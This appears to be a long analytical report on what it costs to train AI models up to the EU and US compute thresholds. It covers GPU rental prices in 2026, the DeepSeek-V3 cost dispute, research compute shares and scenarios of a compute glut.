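Both September prices are from Ornn, but the October row combines two indexes. The November prices are implied rents for the same day, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and they confirm the pattern. By then, reaching a threshold cost over 40% more on B200s than on H100s.

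Training in FP4, which the H100 does not support, could narrow the cost gap between B200s and H100s. If a developer keeps 15% of the operations in BF16, as in the example in the previous section, 10^25 FLOP on B200s at the November rent would cost about $10.7 million, still slightly more than on H100s in FP8.

Customers pay the higher rent because they want memory as well as operations. The H200 is rated for no more operations per second than the H100, but it has more memory, and on 28 November it rented for $6.88 an hour, more than twice the H100's price. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would cost $23.9 million. Extra memory is especially useful for inference, or running a finished model for users. SemiAnalysis observed in the spring that the newest systems were best for inference with large mixture-of-experts models, while H100s could still give the best value for training. A developer that wants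 to reach a threshold as cheaply as possible may therefore do better with H100s, which came out in 2022.

Negotiated prices can differ greatly from spot prices. Tunguz calculates from SpaceX's share-offering documents that the company had agreed to rent out chips in its data centres for an average of $5.27 per GPU-hour. If the chips were all B200s, 10^25 FLOP would cost $8.1 million at that rate, compared with $13.5 million at Ornn's spot price.

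### Why cheaper hardware did not mean cheaper rent

Hardware price-performance is the computing speed a buyer gets for each dollar spent on chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which doubles it every 1.7 years. Epoch divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted spending on them.

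Epoch AI had earlier found slower growth, with a doubling time of 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.46 years for all GPUs. The newer estimate gives more weight to the chips that sold best, so the difference does not necessarily mean progress has sped up.

Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, when most buyers were still choosing H100s. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. By the end of 2025, the GB200, a Blackwell system, delivered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the newer GB300 delivered 2.33 times as much.

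Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each value, so a chip that performs twice as many operations at half the precision scores no better. The legal thresholds count operations regardless of precision. A developer that buys newer chips and also moves to lower precision can therefore cut the cost of reaching a threshold faster than Epoch AI's trend implies.

The cost of 10^25 FLOP fell from about $10.6 million in early 2023 to about $9.5 million on H100s in October 2026. If rents had followed the hardware trend, it would have fallen to about $2.9 million. This estimate uses Epoch AI's growth rate of 45% a year, before adjusting for inflation, and extends it past the end of 2025, where the data stop.

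Part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the purchase price of new chips, while a rented H100 did no more work per hour in 2026 than in 2023. Better chips usually push down the rent of older ones, because customers who can get B200s won't pay more per operation for an H100. In 2026 many customers could not get B200s, so they competed for H100s instead.

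Demand grew quickly. SemiAnalysis points to coding tools, image and video generation, and AI agents that carry out long tasks. It reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later. AI companies also renewed the leases on their older chips, which kept those chips off the market.

Meanwhile, a memory shortage limited supply. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading towards four times their year-earlier level for one and five times for the other. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, which led some cloud companies to delay or cancel new clusters. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Higher server prices probably also slowed the improvement in hardware price-performance, but Epoch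 AI's series ends too early to show it.

SemiAnalysis argued that rents could go much higher, since customers who earn five or ten times what they spend on AI tools have little reason to stop spending. It sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from an active market, but its spring forecast of rising rents held for most of the year.

The price of using AI fell over the same period. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) finds that Silicon Data's GPU rents rose during 2026 while the price customers pay per token fell. Phillips attributes the drop in token prices to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheaper tokens don't lower the cost of training a new model to 10^25 FLOP.

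Companies that design their own chips depend less on rental prices. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 more than four times. These figures use what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, so an outside customer would not get the same prices. But for Google's own training runs, the chip cost per operation may be a small fraction of what a developer pays for Nvidia hardware, even though both face the same compute threshold.

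### Falling rents in November

SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the newest chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November, as 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports. For most of these contracts, it was the first monthly decline on record. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

SpaceX cut its rental prices for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a Cailian Press report that SpaceX资讯 (2026) reposted in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. On chips as fast as a B200, this would lower the cost of 10^25 FLOP from about $23 million to between $15 million and $19 million. By 23 November, according to the same report, Ornn's B300 price was 24% below its October high and its H200 price was 16% below its November high.

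Anthropic has also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, 自由時報 reports in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). SpaceX is offering them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, well below Ornn's $6.53.

SemiAnalysis attributes the November decline to new supply, not weaker demand. For most of 2026, AI labs and the largest cloud companies had tied up nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years, leaving few for shorter leases. Now Nvidia and its partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts. New US export rules have also freed up about 300 megawatts previously rented to overseas customers.

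Falling rents may not help every developer. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that rents were dropping for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). A 90-day run to 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, fits within 5,000 GPUs and takes only about 700 if they are B200s. A run of the same length to 10^26 FLOP, the US state threshold, takes about 7,100 B200s, or more than twice as many H100s, working together as one cluster. Musk has an interest in high rents, but if he is right, the EU threshold is getting cheaper to reach while the US state threshold is getting more expensive, and 10^26 FLOP would cost more than ten times as much as 10^25.

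This split may not last long. According to 凤凰网, customers can already reserve up to 20,000 GB300s from February 2027, at a negotiable price. That many chips would be more than enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

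## What belongs in the cost of a training run? The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests. DeepSeek put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. A month later, the SemiAnalysis report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

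The $5.576 million and $1.6 billion figures could both be accurate, because the first is the rental value of the chips for one training run and the second is the purchase price of all the servers available to DeepSeek. Some news reports nevertheless treated the larger number as a correction of the smaller one. The cost of reaching a compute threshold is much more comparable to the $5.576 million, because it also covers a single run.

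### What DeepSeek counted

DeepSeek set out its calculation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. According to Patel and colleagues, the H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

| Phase | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
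| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 hourly rate is an assumption. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, according to Patel and colleagues, so it may never have paid rent for these chips. But $2 was a fair market price, because one-year H100 contracts cost $1.90 to $2.10 an hour in that quarter. At the $2.74 an hour that customers were paying for H100s in October 2026, the same GPU-hours would cost $7.6 million.

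DeepSeek says in the report that the total leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a model to see what difference it makes. The total also includes little or no waste, because the run went unusually well. DeepSeek never had to restart training from an earlier version of the model, so Clark's 50% allowance for failures would have been far too high.

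The table probably also omits the cost of training a model from DeepSeek's R1 series, which was trained to reason through problems step by step. DeepSeek used this model during post-training to improve V3's reasoning, and five thousand GPU-hours would hardly have been enough to train the R1 model as well.

### The reaction in January 2025

V3's cost became famous after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Investors worried that companies could now build leading models with far fewer chips, and Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value in one day, according to TechSpot. V3's cost also contrasted sharply with American spending. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2023 that training foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News.

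People often quoted the V3 figure as the cost of R1. Epoch AI complained at the time that public discussion kept confusing V3's pre-training with the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline figure wrong, and compared it to quoting one item from a product's parts list as the price of the whole product. They gave several estimates of their own:

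- **More than $500 million** for hardware over the company's history. This is a minimum that they were confident DeepSeek had passed.
- **About $1.6 billion** for the purchase of servers.
- **$944 million** for operating them.

They based these on an estimate that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the slower H20. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two firms used them for trading, research, serving users and training. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that stock, for less than two months.

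Patel and colleagues were therefore right that no one could have built DeepSeek for $6 million, but DeepSeek had not claimed otherwise. The $1.6 billion that TechSpot called the "true costs" was a poor measure of what V3 cost, since DeepSeek could keep using the servers after the run.

### Checking the number of operations

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the formula from parameters and tokens gives:

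6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the US state thresholds. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that V3 was well above the EU threshold.

The reported GPU-hours fit this count. Epoch AI calculated that the chips ran at about 23% utilisation, which is low for a language model. It found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs, and instead wondered why the run had been so expensive. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. They give a cost of only $2.9 million, mainly because they imply a much lower price per GPU-hour.

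Neither check is fully independent, since both use numbers that DeepSeek supplied. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but they have to trust the company on the number of tokens. Even so, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it reported, to reach 10^25 FLOP.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times V3's total, for similar or worse performance. Llama also took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the same simple formula, between 11 and 12 times V3's count. Both companies therefore got about 1.2 × 10^18 operations out of each GPU-hour. DeepSeek saved money by needing fewer operations, thanks to a more efficient design and perhaps better data, rather than by buying them more cheaply than Meta.

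At the speed of V3's pre-training, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 8.1 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million at $2 an hour, more than twice Clark's $6.9 million. The run would last five and a half months on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would cost $162 million.

The gap arises because Clark assumed 40% utilisation, while V3's pre-training reached 17% of the same rated speed of 2,000 trillion FLOP per second. (Epoch AI's figure is 23% because it uses a lower rated speed of 1,500 trillion, for a different version of the chip.) A developer with DeepSeek's utilisation would pay about 2.3 times the H100 costs in the previous section. In October 2026, that would have been about $22 million for 10^25 FLOP and $222 million for 10^26.

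Epoch AI attributes the low utilisation to the difficulty of training mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek spread the model's experts, the groups of parameters it switches between, across many GPUs. For each token, the system has to send data to eight experts, most of them on other chips. Epoch AI pessimistically estimates that if all this traffic used the slower network between servers, sending the data to the experts in the forward pass would take more than 11 days of a 55-day run. The system also has to return the results and repeat the process in the backward pass. DeepSeek reduced the delay by transferring data while the chips were calculating and by keeping more of the traffic on faster connections. A less skilled team using the same design would probably have needed more GPU-hours.

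### The $294,000 for R1

In September 2025, *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its supplementary material gave a training cost for R1 for the first time, $294,000. This covers only turning V3's base model into R1. The base model itself cost roughly $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Using DeepSeek's more precise figure of $5.576 million for V3, the two costs total about $5.9 million.

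The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks down the cost. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a preliminary model that learned to reason purely through reinforcement learning, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Producing training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, again at an assumed $2 each. The cost excludes earlier experiments in which DeepSeek tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100s.

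Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the original paper because it would reveal more GPUs than the public story suggested. DeepSeek's later disclosure does not support this, although it is the company's own account. Epoch AI had guessed that R1's training cost about $1 million, more than three times the disclosed figure.

In its estimate, Epoch AI assumed, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, that the model produced 65,536 answers in each step of reinforcement learning. The real number was 512. With so few answers, training R1-Zero should have taken very little GPU time, but it took 101,000 GPU-hours. The chips must have done far less arithmetic per hour than in pre-training. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers. If they averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, its method gives less than 10^22 FLOP, about 1% of what the chips could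 have done at their rated speed. Longer answers would raise that percentage, but it would still be far below 23%.

Low utilisation is normal in reinforcement learning because the model generates its answers one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time moving data instead of calculating. R1's training therefore added about 5% to V3's GPU-hours but, on this estimate, less than 1% to its operations. A developer that moves money from pre-training to reinforcement learning may spend just as much on compute but end up further below a threshold.

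### From one run to the whole company

Before the dispute over V3, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues had estimated the cost of AI models in several ways in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). Their preferred method for a final run adds hardware depreciation to the cost of electricity, assuming that chips lose about 28% of their value each year. By this measure, the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $40 million.

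Buying the hardware for that run cost about $800 million, 20 times the run's $40 million cost, which already includes its share of the hardware price. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gave figures about twice as high, on average, as the preferred method. Cottier and colleagues thought these figures were too high for large developers, which usually own their chips or negotiate private deals.

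They then estimated the full cost of developing four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning brought total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run (90% confidence interval). For GPT-4, this raised the hardware cost to $90 million. The shares of total development cost were:

- 47% to 64% for hardware;
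- 29% to 49% for research and engineering staff, including the value of their shares in the company;
- 2% to 6% for energy.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, as the newest of the four models dates from 2023. They also leave out the cost of acquiring data and most of the cost of data-centre buildings. DeepSeek's table for V3 leaves out data and staff costs.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for Epoch AI, gives newer evidence on the share of spending that goes to experiments. The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final training runs from the number of operations in each run, assuming rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour, and compared it with the disclosed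 spending. They also used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These companies spent between 4 and 10 times as much on research compute as on their final runs. Cottier and colleagues' range was 1.2 to 4, but they counted only the compute that went towards one model, while Denain and Wu included basic research and models that the companies never released.

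The shares are also uncertain. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially hard to estimate. Z.ai's research total includes only what it paid outside suppliers for compute. Because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

If DeepSeek followed the same pattern, research compute for V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. Staff would have cost a comparable amount. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's workforce at about 150 in January 2025. Cottier and colleagues assumed median pay of $330,000 a year for AI researchers and engineers. At that rate, 150 people would cost about $50 million a year, though average pay in China may well be lower.

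| Measure | DeepSeek | GPT-4, from Cottier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $5.6 million at market rent | $40 million for hardware depreciation and energy |
| Final run and experiments | $25–58 million, if its final-run share was typical | $90 million for hardware depreciation |
| Staff | Perhaps $50 million a year | 29–49% of development cost, across four models |
| Purchase of the chips used in the run | About $82 million, at $40,000 per GPU | $800 million |
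| Purchase of all servers | About $1.6 billion, from Patel and colleagues | No estimate |

The $40,000 is the price from the earlier example of a company that buys its GPUs.

### DeepSeek's spending in 2026

DeepSeek's total spending has since grown much faster than the likely cost of its final runs. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the company spent about 11 billion yuan (roughly $1.5 billion) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, up from about 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025. The spending includes renting servers and buying chips and other equipment. *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (Li, 2026) reports that the rising cost of computing has led DeepSeek to drop its long-standing resistance to outside investors.

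The same accounts give a much lower cost if it is measured by expenses instead of spending. DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan in those seven months and a net loss of 715 million, which implies expenses of about 1.2 billion. Most of the 11 billion therefore cannot have counted as an expense in that period, presumably because much of it was spent on chips that depreciate over several years.

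In 2026, DeepSeek also released V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 3% below the EU threshold. At the speed of V3's pre-training, that would take 7.9 million H800-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost $16 million, about 1% of what DeepSeek spent on infrastructure between January and July.

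Whether V4-Pro passed 10^25 FLOP depends on how much compute its later training used and how DeepSeek counts it. The company trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used them to teach a single final model. If all of this work counts, it would need to add only 3 × 10^23 FLOP to pass the threshold, well within the 30% error the European Commission allows.

### Repeating a recipe and devising one

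A developer that already knows which design, data and training methods will work can skip most of the experiments, so the cost of the final run is a good guide to who can afford to produce a similar model. DeepSeek made this easier for others by publishing V3's design, many of its training settings and the model itself. A company devising a new approach must also pay for failed attempts and for researchers who can learn from them. Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek's team took several months to develop one of V3's key features, a more efficient form of attention.

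Denain and Wu argue that companies behind the frontier should therefore be able to use a larger share of their compute for final runs. They can read published research, train on the outputs of better models or concentrate on a goal that another company has shown to be possible. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, used about the same share for final runs as OpenAI did. Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

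Even an imitator would have to spend at least the cost of the final run. It would also need engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, and access to the chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on exporting advanced chips to China.

For frontier developers, reaching a threshold now costs very little compared with their total spending. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At DeepSeek's utilisation and October's H100 rental price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than 0.5% of that.

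Because the European Commission's guidelines exclude failed experiments and exploratory research, most of what these companies spend on research compute may never count toward any model's official total. Suppose two developers each have $100 million for research compute, rent H100s at $2 an hour and train at V3's speed. The first puts 10% of its budget into its final run and reaches 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The second has learned from its competitors which methods work, so it puts 23% into its final run and reaches 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Only the second developer's model would be above the EU threshold, although both spent the same amount and the first did more original research.

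## How cheap could the thresholds become in a compute glut?

Suppose AI companies cut their spending sharply and data centres stood idle. If an H100 then rented for $1 an hour, 10^25 FLOP would cost $3.5 million, compared with about $9.5 million in October 2026. At $0.50 an hour, it would cost $1.7 million. The price is unlikely to fall much below half a million dollars, which is roughly the cost of the electricity alone. 10^26 FLOP would cost ten times as much in each case.

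These scenarios are not forecasts. H100 rental prices rose during 2026, and most published forecasts show a shortage of data centres for at least two more years.

### Why idle chips become cheap, and why they don't stay cheap

In a glut, owners have more chips than customers will rent at a price that covers the chips' full cost. MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, expects one and compares today's data centres with the railways and the early internet's communications networks, where investors also built more than customers would pay for. In his account, prices and supply then collapse until the market balances again.

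Rents can fall a long way because most of a chip's cost comes at the start. SemiAnalysis estimates that even a fairly poor operator, borrowing at 13% interest, can run an H100 server at an all-in cost of $1.525 per GPU-hour, and that the purchase price makes up most of this. The owner has spent that money whether or not anyone rents the chip, so any rent above the extra cost of running it is better than leaving it idle. Most of that extra cost is power, which SemiAnalysis says is a cloud company's largest variable cost.

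Some rents would fall sooner than others. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of on-demand chips usually hold their price steady and cut it only when too many chips stand idle. AI labs rent their largest clusters on four- or five-year contracts, so those rents wouldn't change until the contracts ended. But a lab that no longer needed its chips would still owe the rent, so it would have good reason to sublet them for whatever it could get.

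Low rents eventually reduce supply. If an H100 earns less than about $1.50 an hour, buying a new one loses money, so orders fall. Owners also retire old chips that fail or no longer earn enough to pay for their power. The oldest models tend to go first because they use more electricity per operation. Rents then recover until they cover the cost of a new chip. At $1.525 an hour, 10^25 FLOP costs $5.3 million and 10^26 FLOP costs $53 million. Very cheap compute could therefore last for a few years, but probably not much longer than the working life of the surplus chips.

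### What the thresholds would cost

The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier H100 estimates: FP8, 40% utilisation and no allowance for failures.

| H100 rent per hour | Change from October 2026 | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (October 2026) | – | $9.5 million | $95 million |
| $2.00 | −27% | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| $1.00 | −64% | $3.5 million | $35 million |
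| $0.50 | −82% | $1.7 million | $17 million |
| $0.14 (electricity and cooling only) | −95% | $0.5 million | $5 million |

A rent of $2 would not require a glut, since many one-year contracts cost less than that in January 2026. At $1, owners would lose money on every chip they had bought at full price. At $0.50, they would recover about a third of the full cost.

A less efficient developer would pay more. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) describe AI labs that reached at most 35% utilisation in FP8 on trillion-parameter models. Utilisation of 35% would add 14% to every figure in the table. At DeepSeek-V3's pre-training speed, reaching the two thresholds would cost $4 million and $40 million at $0.50 an hour.

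Newer chips could make the thresholds even cheaper to reach. A B200 does 2.25 times as many operations per hour as an H100. If a surplus of B200s pushed their rent down to $1 an hour, which is still several times their power cost, an H100 would have to rent for about $0.44 an hour to match their price per operation. At those rents, reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about $1.5 million on either chip.

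Heim and Koessler relied on the cost of compute to keep small developers out of scope. If reaching the EU threshold cost $1.7 million, or even $3.5 million, many startups with ordinary venture funding could afford it.

### The electricity floor

Patel and Nishball give the figures needed to estimate the running cost of an H100 in a large cluster:

1. The GPU draws 700 watts.
2. The processors, network cards and power supplies in its server draw another 575 watts per GPU.
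3. Storage, switches and other equipment add about 10%, which brings the total to 1.4 kilowatts.
4. At $0.078 per kilowatt-hour, this costs $0.11 an hour.

Cooling and losses in the power supply add to this cost. The industry measures them by power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total power to the power its computing equipment uses. SemiAnalysis puts this ratio at about 1.25 for the newest GPU cloud facilities and at 1.4 or more for most colocation sites, which rent space to several companies. That raises the cost to between $0.14 and $0.15 an hour. The earlier example of a company that owns its chips was based on 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, which is somewhat low for a cluster of this kind.

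Two published totals support these figures. Patel and Nishball put the yearly electricity bill for 100,000 H100s at $123.9 million, or $0.14 per GPU-hour. DatacenterDynamics reports that powering 2,000 Nvidia GPUs in Texas costs $2 million a year, or $0.11 per GPU-hour.

At $0.11 an hour, electricity costs about $0.4 million for 10^25 FLOP and $4 million for 10^26 FLOP. Cooling raises these costs to about $0.5 million and $5 million. A developer paying only for electricity and cooling could reach the US state threshold of 10^26 FLOP for less than the $6.9 million that Clark calculated in 2024 for the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

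Rents would probably stop falling well before this point. Owners also have to pay for repairs, technicians and the building, and some would switch their chips off rather than rent them out for almost nothing. The floor depends on the price of electricity. If that price doubled, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $10 million. An owner that had already agreed to buy a fixed amount of electricity could charge less, because it would owe that money anyway.

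### The fall in rents from 2023 to 2024

H100 rental prices have collapsed once before. *$2 H100s* describes the fall. Its author, Cheah, co-founded Featherless.AI, which runs open models for customers and so benefits from cheap chips. In 2023, H100s started at about $4.70 an hour, and some customers paid more than $8. By early 2024, several providers charged about $2.85. In August 2024, customers who bid at auction for a small number of chips, for days or weeks, could get them for $1 to $2 an hour, at least 75% below the peak little more than a year earlier.

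Much of the surplus came from AI startups that had reserved chips for years ahead. Some finished training their models and no longer needed the chips. Others gave up on training their own models when Meta and other companies released good ones for free, because adapting an existing model takes far less compute. Delayed shipments of chips also arrived. Cheah explains that holders of unused clusters had already spent the money, so they preferred to undercut the main providers and be sure of a customer.

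Cheah also estimated that an owner renting out a new H100 by the hour would lose money if the starting rent was below $1.65. He assumed that the GPU cost $50,000 to install and lasted five years, and that its rental price halved over that time. The August auction prices were around or below that level, so a moderate surplus was enough to push part of the market below full cost.

Prices fell much less for most customers. By October 2025, the price of a typical one-year contract had fallen 44% from its early-2023 level. The auction prices were also for small clusters, and Cheah expected prices for large ones to stay at $2.90 or more. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $101 million at $2.90. The auction prices, which were for occasional weeks on a few dozen chips, work out to $35 million to $69 million for the same amount of compute.

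Rents fell while total spending on AI was still growing. A collapse in investment could push them down further and affect large clusters as well.

Low rents can also rise again quickly. TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that the rent for a B200 fell from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 later that year. The rent had risen to $9.52 an hour by 28 November 2026.

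### Scharre's projection for 10^26 FLOP

Better chips could make the thresholds much cheaper to reach even without a glut. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2024) projected how far they would lower the cost of 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's executive order had set a threshold at that level a few months earlier.

Scharre started from estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that the final run cost $50 million. He assumed that the compute for the largest models doubled every 7 months and their cost every 9.7 months. On those trends, a developer would first reach 10^26 FLOP in early 2024, for about $155 million. From then on, he assumed the cost would fall as hardware price-performance kept doubling every 2.1 years. By 2029, 10^26 FLOP would cost $30 million. All his figures are in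 2022 dollars.

The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1 years is 1.6 to 2.91 years. The 2029 cost would be about $18 million at 1.6 years and about $47 million at 2.91 years.

His starting point was high by the standard of H100 rents. On a one-year contract in early 2024, 10^26 FLOP cost $87 million to $108 million. The fairest check is therefore to apply his rate of decline to the middle of that range, about $97 million:

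| Date | Scharre's rate of decline, from $97 million | Cost on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $56 million | $59 million |
| October 2026 | $40 million | $95 million |

Until October 2025, H100 rents followed the trend almost exactly. A year later, 10^26 FLOP cost more than twice as much as the trend implied, and adjusting for inflation would close only a small part of the gap. Scharre's own projection, which starts from $155 million, gives about $64 million for October 2026, or a little over $70 million in 2026 dollars. That is also well below the actual cost that month, which was $95 million at transaction rents and $123 million at advertised rents.

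Hardware price-performance is not a reliable guide to rental prices. Scharre called his figures projections of existing trends, not predictions, and assumed no sudden changes in spending or hardware.

Scharre's trend leads to low prices even without a glut. To reach 10^26 FLOP for $30 million, a developer would have to rent H100s at about $0.86 an hour, less than in the $1 scenario. If a glut cut H100 rents to $0.50 an hour in 2027, the cost would fall to a level that his central projection doesn't reach until around 2031.

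Scharre concluded that training a model at the threshold would cost tens of millions of dollars through the 2020s, so only a fairly small number of developers could do it. On H100s, the cost was below his projection in 2024 and 2025 and above it in 2026, but it never fell below about $50 million, which fits his conclusion. A deep glut could weaken it, but even at $0.50 an hour the cost would be in the tens of millions. He also projected algorithmic progress, which affects how much compute a given capability needs but not the price of an operation.

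### What cheap rent does not buy

A developer also needs enough chips in one place. Training splits the work across chips that constantly exchange results, so a thousand chips scattered over twenty data centres are a poor substitute for a thousand in one building. The table shows how long H100 clusters of different sizes take to reach each threshold.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
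|---|---|---|
| 512 | 9 months | Nearly 8 years |
| 1,600 | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 5,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 16,000 | 9 days | 90 days |

In the 2024 surplus, the underused clusters typically had 8 to 64 servers (64 to 512 GPUs). Even the largest of these would have needed nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP, and none could have reached 10^26 in a useful amount of time.

A future glut could put much larger clusters up for rent. The long contracts that SemiAnalysis describes cover 50 to 100 megawatts or more, enough for about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s. If a lab sublet a 50-megawatt cluster, a tenant could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 27 days, even if the GB300s were only as fast as B200s. Cluster size would then limit developers less than it did in 2024.

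Large clusters are also hard to run. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each GPU's network link fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure about every 26 minutes. A cluster of 16,000 would have one about every 2.7 hours, and a cluster of 1,600 about one a day. A single failed link can put a whole server out of action. Most leading labs recover by copying the lost data from the memory of other GPUs, so they lose at most one step of training. Many smaller firms still reload an older saved copy and repeat the work done since. Patel and Nishball estimate that recovering from memory instead can add several percentage points to utilisation.

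The network within a cluster matters too. Meta divided a cluster of 32,000 GPUs into eight groups, with connections between groups seven times slower than those inside them. A run on 16,000 GPUs would span about four such groups, and its engineers would have to arrange the work so that little data crossed between them. A developer that rented idle chips at short notice would have to accept the network the chips' owner had built.

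Few people have managed a large training run. Cheah estimated in 2024 that fewer than 50 teams worldwide were training models from scratch on 16 or more servers, and that fewer than 20 of those made models with 70 billion parameters or more. Scharre points out that for some startups, finding people who can manage a large run may be as much of an obstacle as the cost. A compute glut wouldn't necessarily lower their pay. At American rates, 150 researchers and engineers might earn $50 million a year, about three times what the compute for 10^26 FLOP would cost at $0.50 an hour.

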